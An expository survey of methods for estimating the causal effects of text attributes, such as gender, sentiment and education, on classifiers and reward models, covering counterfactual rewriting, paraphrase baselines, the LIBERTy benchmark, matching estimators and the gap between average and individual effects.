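Reber and colleagues first tested the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be almost zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and used GPT-4o for the rewrites. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, then rewrote that version so that it did, and both rewrites had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as typos increased, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

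In a second experiment, Reber and colleagues used DistilBERT, an ordinary text classifier, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They estimated the effect of a review's length while making long reviews increasingly common among the positive ones. The naive difference changed greatly with this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. The true effect in both experiments was assumed rather than measured, though the assumption is sound, especially for the vowel.

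For several leading reward models, the naive difference gave much larger estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller estimated effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. If so, a newer model designed to reduce this preference has improved less than it seems. No one knows the true effects, so this conclusion depends on the two assumptions.

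In one of the published samples, a rewrite went badly wrong. The original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o instead explained the Task Rabbit service, and the second rewrite kept the explanation. The rewards were 0.077 for the original, 0.108 for the first rewrite and 0.094 for the second. Comparing the first rewrite with the second instead of the original reduces the estimated effect of sentiment from 0.031 to 0.014, but the 0.014 is the difference between two versions of the explanation, not of the original request for clarification.

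Some attributes don't apply to every text. For example, after two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes included the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined. Another check is to compare the average scores of the originals and the second rewrites. Both have the same attribute value, so a difference in their averages reveals side effects of rewriting. The check is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

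### Changing the gender, or just the wording

Even a precise edit that adds no style, such as swapping "he" for "she", is hard to interpret, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?*. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam dataset, where gender was clinically irrelevant. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased part of a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

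Yang and colleagues connect this to a known problem in causal inference, multiple versions of a treatment. An editor can rewrite a text to make the patient female by changing the pronouns, adding the word "female" or changing the name. Each version also changes which words the model reads and how they fit together. If the versions have different effects on the output, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

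Researchers have three standard ways to handle multiple versions of the same change. They can define the change so narrowly that the remaining versions are equivalent, show that the effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average over versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third approach, asking whether the targeted edit changes the output more than a harmless rewording does.

### A paraphrase of the same size

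The comparison is fair only if both edits change about the same amount of text. In a test with medical triage questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer about self-care in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). When paraphrases altered 60% of the tokens, it changed its answer in 14% of cases.

Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the gender swap changes in each text, and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts, and if none succeeds, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. For one patient, the swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

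For each text they then compute

Δ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase),

where d measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for two texts. One choice for d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. A paired t-test asks whether the mean of Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because a borderline case is likely to react strongly to both edits, and the subtraction removes much of that shared sensitivity. Using probabilities also helps, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the answer unchanged and doesn't count as a flip.

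Gender had to affect the answers to "Is this patient male?", and in the test, swapping it flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers.

### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues used the method to re-examine the MedPerturb study, which had reported that changes to gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three triage questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for the smaller model and a "colourful" style with exclamations and words such as "really". Even these results need some caution, because the colourful edit often changed so much text that the paraphrases couldn't match it.

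The table shows how the results depend on the data and the test.

| Data | Edit | Texts | Result compared with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | gender | 919 | significant for one of two models |
| MedPerturb | gender, style | 100 | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| DiscrimEval, decisions about people | race, gender, age | 70 | 0 of 14 comparisons significant |
| Bias-in-Bios, professor or nurse | gender | 4,472 | significant for both models |

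For the biographies, Yang and colleagues also tested which direction the gender swap moved the predictions. They coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, and used regression to estimate the effect on the log-odds of "professor". Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models. The swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because most predictions were far from the boundary between the two professions.

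### Is a paraphrase the right baseline?

The main difficulty is that a test of size can miss an effect with a consistent direction. Suppose that changing a patient from male to female lowers a score by 0.02, and that the incidental wording of any edit moves it up or down by 0.05. The gender swap then changes the score by −0.07 or +0.03, which is an average size of 0.05. A paraphrase has the same average size, but its average signed change is zero, while that of the gender swap is −0.02. With 100 patients, the standard error of the average signed change would be only 0.005, so a test of direction would find the effect easily. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to large changes, so it would be slightly higher for the gender swap, but it would show the effect far less clearly than a test of direction.

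In DiscrimEval, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model. This shift was twice the one in the biographies but did not pass the test, which used only 70 scenarios and ignored the direction of the shift. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression fits these comparisons less directly because each one compares a group with a single reference profile. The model could still consistently favor one group.

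Signed averages also need a baseline, because rewording can shift predictions consistently in one direction. In a replication of a study on pain treatment, paraphrases and even an irrelevant added sentence shifted GPT-2's average probability of refusing treatment. This weakens the case that race itself caused the differences between groups, but general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why three of the five significant differences went against Asian men.

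A paraphrase may also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, so a triage model might correctly change its prediction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make the baseline too high and the test too strict. Even if the paraphrase and the gender swap change the same number of tokens, those tokens may not be equally important, since the paraphrase may alter a symptom while the swap alters only a pronoun.

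*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) controls the meaning more strictly by generating several presentations of the same candidate profile and automatically excluding any that change the evidence of the candidate's qualifications. The language models tested still made unstable decisions, so changes in meaning are unlikely to account for all of the sensitivity to wording.

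When a language model rewrites the text, the same model should also write the baseline. An auditor could ask it for two versions of a CV, one reworded with the gender kept and one with the gender changed. Both would have the rewriter's style, much as in the double rewrite, so the signed difference between the classifier's predictions for them would estimate the effect of gender.

A non-significant result may also mean that the sample was too small to detect an effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gender swap caused 0.8 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing (p = 0.27). This implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between −2 and +3 points. Even equal flip rates would not mean that the swap had no effect, because about one patient in seven received a different answer after a change that should not have mattered.

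## LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known text-generating process

On CEBaB, an editor has to guess what else the diner would have written. Toker and colleagues avoid this guess in LIBERTy by controlling the whole process that produces the texts. They write down a causal model, draw attribute values from it, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text. Because they record every random input, they can change one attribute and rerun the process with the same random inputs. This gives a structural counterfactual that is exact for that process. They call it "silver" instead of "gold" because the process and its texts are synthetic.

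### One CV in three steps

The causal model for the CV data first draws gender, race and age group at random. It then computes every other attribute as a weighted sum of earlier attributes plus random noise, rounded to the nearest level on a scale. Education, for example, is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise),

where 0 means high school and 3 means a doctorate. Women have the value 0 for gender and men have 1, while race runs from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian).

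One published CV belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years of experience in digital marketing and a low socioeconomic status. To find out how the CV would have read if she had been a man, we can follow a procedure by Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs:

1. Keep the random inputs. Toker and colleagues saved the noise for each attribute, so there is no need to infer it.
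2. Change the attribute. Gender goes from 0 to 1, while race and age stay the same because gender does not influence them.
3. Propagate the change and regenerate. The equations give new values for everything downstream of gender, and GPT-4o writes a CV from these values.

The table uses the paper's equations, with noise values chosen for illustration.

| Attribute | Sum before rounding | Noise | Woman | Man |
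|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.05 | 0.45, high school | 0.85, bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.10 | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.10 | 0.60, 6–10 years | 0.90, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.30 | −0.30, no | 0.20, no |
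| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.10 | 0.25, no | 0.40, no |
| Hiring label | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.00 | 0.30, not recommended | 0.60, potential hire |

The man has a degree and a better hiring label. If the noise value for education had been −0.4, he would also have stopped at high school, and the two CVs would differ only in gender. The individual effect therefore depends on random inputs that a reader of the CV can't see.

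The benchmark compares an estimator's answer with the change in f's output between two texts. This comparison is valid even if the equations don't describe real labour markets, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### From attribute values to text

GPT-4o receives the attribute values, a persona and a template. For a CV, the persona contains a reason for choosing the job, a professional skill and a family anecdote. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 990 personas and 1,235 templates for the CV data.

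GPT-4o generates the texts at temperature zero, so it always outputs the most probable next token. At a higher temperature it would sample tokens partly at random, and a second run could produce an entirely different text unless those random choices were recorded. Temperature zero alone would produce only one text for each combination of attribute values, so the personas and templates add variety. An original and its counterfactual share the same persona and template.

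The counterfactual can still differ in unexpected ways. When Toker and colleagues changed the marketer's status from low to medium, both versions kept the story of her interrupting a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy, but the second also mentions opportunities to lead teams. In another pair, changing a nurse's gender also removed the nurse's name and a remark about an earlier qualification. These differences count as part of the counterfactual because GPT-4o produced them from the changed input. But no estimator could predict them from the original text alone, so a perfect score is probably impossible.

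Thirteen annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible they were as an original and its counterfactual. They found 94% of the intended attribute values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. If GPT-4o leaves an applicant's status out of both versions, the reference effect of status reflects only incidental differences in wording.

### Three datasets

| Dataset | Text | Label | Attributes | Test pairs |
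|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview between a nurse and HR | no violence, verbal or physical | gender, age, race, tenure, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong | 932 |
| CV screening | personal statement | not recommended, potential hire or recommended | gender, age, race, education, status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

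The texts average more than 300 words. Each dataset also has about 1,500 texts for training and testing the classifiers being explained and 500 for the explanation methods, all without counterfactuals.

In the violence and CV data, the attributes cause the label, and some also influence one another. The violence graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can each cause a headache, but the other symptoms don't influence one another.

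### Other ways to rerun a text

Toker and colleagues wrote the equations by hand, whereas Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use a language model to supply them. The user draws the causal graph and lists a few possible sentences for each variable. The program gives the model only the sentences for a variable's direct causes, then draws one of the listed options according to the model's probabilities. In a toy example, GPT-2 is given a sentence saying that the weather is cold, and the options are going to the gym and running outside. The user could also reverse the arrow and make the weather depend on the choice of exercise.

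To create a counterfactual, Bynum and Cho keep the background variables and everything that isn't downstream of the change. They redraw the downstream sentences with new random choices, so two runs can differ by chance. They wanted to test methods for estimating treatment effects, and even the best methods struggled with individual effects. Their short, ready-made sentences would need considerable extension to produce a CV.

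Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, hold the random choices fixed as well. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the token with the highest total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Suppose "good" scores 1.5 and "great" scores 2.0, and their random numbers are 0.9 and 0.1. The totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the model writes "good". If a change raises the score of "great" by 0.5, its total becomes 2.6 with the same random number, and the model writes "great".

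When the random numbers used to generate a text weren't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues draw a set that would have produced that text. A benchmark could use this method to generate counterfactuals at temperatures above zero. But the results would depend partly on a convention, the choice of sampling procedure, because other procedures give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

Keeping the random numbers fixed doesn't guarantee a small change to the text. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences about the museum. About 55% of the new sentences placed it in Rome, and many also differed in unrelated ways. In one, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. Each new token changes the context for the tokens after it, so small differences accumulate. The same can happen at temperature zero, which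 may explain why the marketer came to lead teams.

### Scoring the order of two effects

LIBERTy uses CEBaB's error distance, averaged over the cosine distance, the L2 distance and the norm difference. It also scores order-faithfulness on individual texts, whereas Gat and colleagues defined it for average effects. For each text, Toker and colleagues take two attribute changes and subtract the reference effect of one from that of the other. They do the same with the estimated effects, then compute the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign.

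Suppose the two changes to a CV are a degree instead of a high-school diploma and a man instead of a woman:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect of education | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Reference effect of gender | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Reference difference | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Estimated effect of education | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
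| Estimated effect of gender | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Estimated difference | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Guessing each sign at random gives 0.5 on average. An estimator that often estimates exactly the same effect for both changes can score below 0.5 without reversing the order, because a difference of zero doesn't match a positive or a negative one.

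### Scores

Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model to predict the labels, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Each cell gives the error distance (lower is better) followed by the order-faithfulness (higher is better).

| Method | Average | CVs | Disease | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to the label | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 |
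| Matching, similar predicted attributes | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.73 |
| Matching, same labels | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Matching, off-the-shelf embedding | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| LEACE | 0.65 / 0.46 | – | 0.65 / 0.46 | – |

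LEACE removes from f's internal encoding everything that a linear model could use to detect the attribute. It can remove an attribute, such as a symptom, but can't change one value into another, such as nurse into manager, so Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data and the three fine-tuned classifiers. On the same data and classifiers, rewriting averages 0.59 and 0.47 and the best matching method averages 0.29 and 0.79, so LEACE is only slightly behind rewriting.

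Rewriting's order-faithfulness of 0.49 is no better than guessing. It falls to 0.10 for Llama on the disease data, which is lower than random errors would produce. Ties probably explain this, since many rewrites may have left Llama's output unchanged. Matching is less prone to ties because it averages three matches for each estimate.

### Why rewriting lost its lead

On CEBaB, rewriting had about half the error of matching with an off-the-shelf embedding. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts, because language models imitate CEBaB's human edits well. A structural counterfactual instead follows the equations, which a rewriter can't access.

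This explanation fits the effect of gender in the CV data, where gender affects the hiring label only through education. Toker and colleagues told Gemini which attributes might change along with gender, but not by how much. If Gemini changes the pronouns but not the degree, the edited CV leaves out the indirect effect.

It doesn't fit the disease data as well. Five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so for most changes Gemini only had to add, remove or adjust one symptom, yet rewriting had its worst scores there. On the other two datasets, rewriting's error distance is close to the off-the-shelf embedding's (0.47 against 0.51 for violence, 0.52 against 0.50 for CVs), though it orders effects less well. When GPT-4o was the explained classifier for CVs, rewriting had the lowest error distance of any method, at 0.43. Much of its deficit in the overall average therefore comes from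 the disease data.

Another possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the pool of matches. If it tends to describe a mild headache in the same few phrases, the fine-tuned classifiers can learn to rely on those phrases. A match would contain them, but Gemini might describe the headache differently. Toker and colleagues see the shared source as a legitimate advantage of matching, and an auditor's pool of real reviews would also share a source with the reviews under study. But thousands of diners write more varied texts than one model at temperature zero, so synthetic data probably makes matching look better than it would on real reviews.

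However, rewriting can outperform matching even when the reference texts are synthetic. In Gat and colleagues' test on tweets, GPT-4 wrote the reference texts, and rewriting had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Those references were edits of existing tweets, which supports Toker and colleagues' explanation, but matching was also at a disadvantage because it was restricted to matches on other subjects. Using GPT-4o for the rewriting on LIBERTy, or Gemini to paraphrase the pool of matches, would help separate the possible causes.

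The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data. They called the one that names the confounders and mediators the best and used it in all their other experiments, but it ranked third in their results, with 0.57 and 0.54. The best prompt, which the paper calls "Fix All", scored 0.54 and 0.58. Despite its name, it listed every attribute and told Gemini that some might need to change. An improvement of this size would not close the gap to the best matching method.

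### An embedding that failed on one benchmark and won on the other

The best-performing method on LIBERTy matches texts by their embeddings from a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the label. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes similarity between embeddings more meaningful. But on CEBaB, an embedding fine-tuned to predict star ratings had the same error as random matching (0.66 with one match). Toker and colleagues describe their matching results as similar to those of Gat and colleagues, but the results for this method conflict.

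The breakdown by explained classifier gives a clue. These are the error distances on LIBERTy, averaged over the three datasets:

| Explained classifier | Encoder fine-tuned to the label | Off-the-shelf embedding | Same labels | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
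| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuned encoder's advantage is by far the largest when the explained classifier is another DeBERTa trained on the same label. It is hardly better than the off-the-shelf embedding for the two models that were only prompted. Its overall lead therefore depends on how closely it resembles f, and an auditor of a commercial model can't assume a close resemblance.

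On CEBaB, the resemblance seems to have increased the error. With one match, the rating-trained embedding's error was 0.12 higher than the off-the-shelf embedding's for RoBERTa, which had been trained on the same ratings, but only 0.03 higher for the two Llama models.

The failure on CEBaB probably arises because this embedding pairs reviews that f scores alike, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Suppose f gives 0.7 to a review with good food and bad service, and would give 0.9 to the counterfactual with good service. If the match is a review with good service and mediocre food that also gets 0.7, the estimated effect is zero instead of 0.2. More data would make this bias worse, because such matches are easier to find in a larger pool.

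The same could be happening on LIBERTy, but the paper's results don't show whether it is, because they combine the three distances and omit the sizes of the estimated effects. DeBERTa's average error distance of 0.16 means that the cosine distance is at most about 0.48, so most estimates must have roughly the right direction, but their size is much less certain. Judging by how much DeBERTa's outputs changed, its reference effects have an average length of a little under 0.4. An estimator that always had the right direction but gave only 40% of each effect's size would have an error distance of about 0.15 and perfect order-faithfulness. The winning score is therefore compatible with estimates that are much too small.

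The two encoders may also represent attributes differently. An encoder trained on star ratings could combine praise for food and praise for service into one measure of how positive a review is, while an encoder trained on hiring labels might represent education and experience separately, so that matched texts agree on both. This would explain the better directions on LIBERTy, but neither paper tests it.

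### How strongly the classifiers respond

Toker and colleagues also use structural counterfactuals to measure how strongly each classifier responds to an attribute. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and then average this number over the pairs. They compare this average with the simulated effect, which is the attribute's effect on the label in the causal model.

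| Data | Attribute | Simulated effect | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Violence | age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Violence | race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Violence | department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| CVs | gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| CVs | age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CVs | race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
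| CVs | education | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| CVs | certificates | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuned classifiers can learn the simulated effects from their training data. Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 reproduces these effects best. This is clearly true for the violence data, but on the CVs DeBERTa comes closer on average, and Qwen2.5 predicts the right label only 49% of the time.

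GPT-4o's responses to gender and age are weaker than the simulated effects in both datasets, although its prompts included instructions to take demographic information into account. Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to ignore such information. Other results make this explanation less convincing. GPT-4o's response to race in the violence data is stronger than the simulated effect, and on the CVs its response to certificates is as weak, relative to the simulated effect, as its response to age. Llama responds about equally weakly to every attribute in the violence data, including the nurse's department.

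There is also no reason to expect GPT-4o or Llama to match the simulated effects, because neither model was given the simulated labels. Toker and colleagues say the comparison makes sense only for classifiers trained on the data. Other models could reasonably apply different standards to applicants and give a certificate less weight than the simulation's equations do.

A classifier with a low score for gender may still treat men and women differently. The score ignores the direction of each change, so it also includes reactions to incidental differences in wording, like those Yang and colleagues found with paraphrases. It also measures the total effect, including the response to any change of degree, so GPT-4o's 0.21 doesn't show how it would score a man and a woman with the same career.

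## What an average effect says about one prediction

Suppose a classifier scores CVs from 0 to 1. Changing the applicant from a woman to a man raises the score by 0.3 in half of the CVs and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, perhaps because the classifier scores men higher for engineering jobs and women higher for nursing jobs. The average effect of gender is 0, and an auditor with a perfect counterfactual for every CV would report 0. But changing the gender shifts every score by 0.3, so the mean absolute effect, the average size of the individual effects regardless of direction, is 0.3.

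The average effect of 0 is correct across all the CVs but wrong for every individual applicant, and neither confounding nor bad rewrites cause this mismatch.

### Accepted only because of the attribute

The same problem arises with decisions. Suppose the classifier accepts 60% of the CVs when they have an attribute and 50% of the same CVs when they don't. The average effect on acceptance is 10 percentage points, which means the attribute changed the outcome for at least 10% of the applicants, and possibly more.

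Every CV belongs to one of four groups. The classifier accepts it either way (a share *a* of the CVs), only with the attribute (*b*), only without it (*c*) or not at all (*d*). The two acceptance rates give

a + b = 0.6 and a + c = 0.5.

Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of a set of CVs with the attribute and 50% of the same CVs without it. Let *a* be the share accepted both with and without the attribute, and *b* the share accepted only with it, so *b* = 0.6 − *a*. The share *a* can't exceed 0.5, because the classifier accepts only 50% of the CVs without the attribute. It can't be below 0.1, because 60% and 50% add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the CVs must be accepted in both versions. The share accepted only because of the attribute therefore lies between 10% and 50%.

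| | Accepted either way | Only with the attribute | Only without it | Rejected either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest share | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Largest share | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

Both rows have the same acceptance rates, so more data on those rates can't distinguish them. If p₁ is the acceptance rate with the attribute and p₀ is the rate without it, the share accepted only with the attribute is at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀.

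For a rejected applicant who lacks the attribute, the range is even wider. The classifier rejects half of the CVs without the attribute, and there are between 10% and 50% of all CVs that it would reject without the attribute but accept with it. The chance that the attribute would have changed this applicant's result is therefore between 20% and 100%.

If we assume that the attribute never hurts an applicant, which statisticians call monotonicity, then nobody is accepted only without it, and the range for the share narrows to exactly 10%. This assumption may be reasonable for an extra qualification, but the opening example shows how it can fail for gender.

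Splitting the CVs into groups can also narrow the range. Suppose half of them are for engineering jobs, with acceptance rates of 90% with the attribute and 30% without, and half are for nursing jobs, with rates of 30% and 70%. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. But the share accepted only because of the attribute is now between 60% and 70% in engineering and between 0% and 30% in nursing, so it is between 30% and 50% overall.

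Actual pairs of texts remove the need for bounds. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but an auditor can run f on a CV and on its counterfactual and count the decisions that change. The auditor doesn't have the true counterfactuals, though, and has to use rewrites instead, so the accuracy of the count depends on their quality. Random errors in the rewrites don't cancel as they do in an average, because they add spurious changes in both directions and the count includes both.

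### Three questions about an effect

In the supplement to CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues distinguish three questions, using food as the example:

- How would this diner's bad meal, instead of a good one, have changed f's output on the review? (the individual effect)
- How would the same change affect f's output on average, over all dining experiences? (the average effect)
- How large is the influence of food on f's output over all dining experiences? (the absolute average effect)

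An applicant who contests a rejection needs the individual effect. A regulator who wants to know whether a classifier disadvantages women overall needs the average effect, including its sign. A developer deciding which attributes to investigate first needs a measure of size that is comparable across attributes, which the third quantity provides. Abraham and colleagues consider the individual question the most practical and scored estimators only on that.

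An attribute can change individual predictions and still have an absolute average effect of 0. Abraham and colleagues compute the average effect for each pair of attribute values, drop the signs and average the results. On CEBaB, the three average effects of food on BERT's rating have sizes of 1.90, 1.00 and 0.82 stars, so the absolute average effect is 1.24 stars, compared with 0.92 for service. Dropping the signs prevents a change from negative to positive from cancelling the reverse change. Effects on different texts can still cancel, because the averaging over texts comes first, so the absolute average effect of gender in the opening example is still 0.

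The mean absolute effect avoids this by dropping the sign for each text before averaging. Even so, it does not determine the individual effects, as three imaginary classifiers show:

| Effect of gender on the score | Average | Absolute average | Mean absolute | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 in every CV | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| +0.5 in one CV out of five, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
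| +0.3 in half of the CVs, −0.3 in the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first two classifiers differ only in the last column, although the second ignores gender in 80% of the CVs.

### Absolute values before or after averaging

The order of averaging and taking absolute values distorts a comparison in the CausaLM paper. Feder and colleagues tested estimates of the effect of gender on a mood classifier. They built sentences from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and swapped the name and pronouns to get the counterfactuals. For the true effect, they added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each pair of sentences, then averaged the sums. For the naive difference, they averaged the probabilities separately over the sentences about women and those about men, then took the absolute differences between the averages.

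Write dᵢ for the change in the probability of one class in pair i. Over the same n pairs, the naive calculation gives the left side of this inequality and the true effect gives the right side:

|(1/n) Σ dᵢ| ≤ (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|.

The two are equal only if no two changes have opposite signs. Otherwise, the naive difference is smaller, even without confounding.

One version of the data comes close to this situation. Feder and colleagues chose the names at random, so the correlation between gender and mood was only 0.001. The true effect was 0.086, but the naive difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.05. Confounding can't explain this gap, but cancelling effects can. If the swap moved 0.043 of probability from sadness to joy in half of the sentences and the same amount from joy to sadness in the other half, the true effect would be 0.086 and the naive difference would be 0.

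Some of the 0.086 might come from the names themselves, since each swapped sentence received a new name at random and taking absolute values prevents the effects of individual names from canceling out. This part is probably small, because the counterfactuals for race also received new names and the true effect of race was only 0.014.

For race, the naive difference was 0.08, larger than the true effect. That doesn't contradict the inequality, because in practice the naive difference compares different sentences instead of the two halves of each pair, and the two groups of sentences can differ by chance. The 0.08 may also be a misprint, since the lower end of its printed confidence interval is above the upper end.

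Feder and colleagues' own estimator compares the classifier's output with its output after they retrain the underlying language model to hide the attribute. They define it with the absolute value outside the average, but in the experiments they put it inside, as they did for the true effect. This gives their method an advantage over the naive difference that is unrelated to causality. Comparing signed averages for the true effect, their estimator and the naive difference would show how much of the naive difference's error comes from correlated attributes.

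### From the population to one case

Effects can also be averaged within subgroups of texts. In the opening example, the average would be +0.3 for engineering CVs and −0.3 for nursing CVs, which is the exact effect for every applicant in each group. Effects are rarely this uniform within real subgroups.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (December 2025) defines local, subgroup and global explanations. A local explanation is the probability that the prediction would have been different if an attribute had been different, given everything known about one case. A subgroup explanation averages these probabilities over cases that share certain attributes and, usually, the same prediction. The most general global explanation is the probability of each prediction when the attribute is set to the same value for every case.

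The local and subgroup versions use the probability of sufficiency, the paper's term for the chance that a change would be enough to reverse the prediction. The 20% to 100% range for the rejected applicant was a bound on this probability.

The researchers demonstrated the framework on photographs of celebrities' faces, not on text. One classifier judged whether a person was young. They took photographs of people without gray hair whom it classified as young, generated versions with gray hair, and recorded how often the prediction changed to old.

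| Subgroup | People | Share whose prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,505 | 0.318 |
| Women | 986 | 0.181 |
| Men | 519 | 0.580 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |
| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |

The overall figure of 0.318 describes both men and women poorly. The figure for men is also not enough to tell whether the prediction would change for a particular man, since it changed for 301 men and stayed the same for 218. Smaller subgroups are more specific but contain less data, and the figure for women with glasses is based on six people out of 15. The generated images with gray hair were also lower in quality than the others, which may have contributed to the changes.

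Another result shows how far one case can be from the average. When the researchers changed people from young to old, the average probability that the classifier would also change its prediction to old was 0.972, but for one woman it was 0.121.

A single case can have a probability between 0 and 1 because it has more than one possible counterfactual. The classifier still judged this woman young after she aged, unless she also had gray hair or glasses, and the chance of that was 0.121 under the causal model. Using only the graph and the data, the researchers could narrow the probability to between 0.121 and 0.138. If they treated the attributes as independent, so that ageing never led to gray hair or glasses, the probability was 0.

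The total effect of gender on the prediction for one CV is uncertain in the same way. If the applicant were a man, the classifier might accept him only if he also had a degree, and we don't know whether he would have one.

### Averages inside individual estimates

Estimates for a single text often involve averaging too. S-Learner uses only a review's labels, so it gives the same estimate for all reviews with the same labels. At best, that estimate is the average effect across those reviews.

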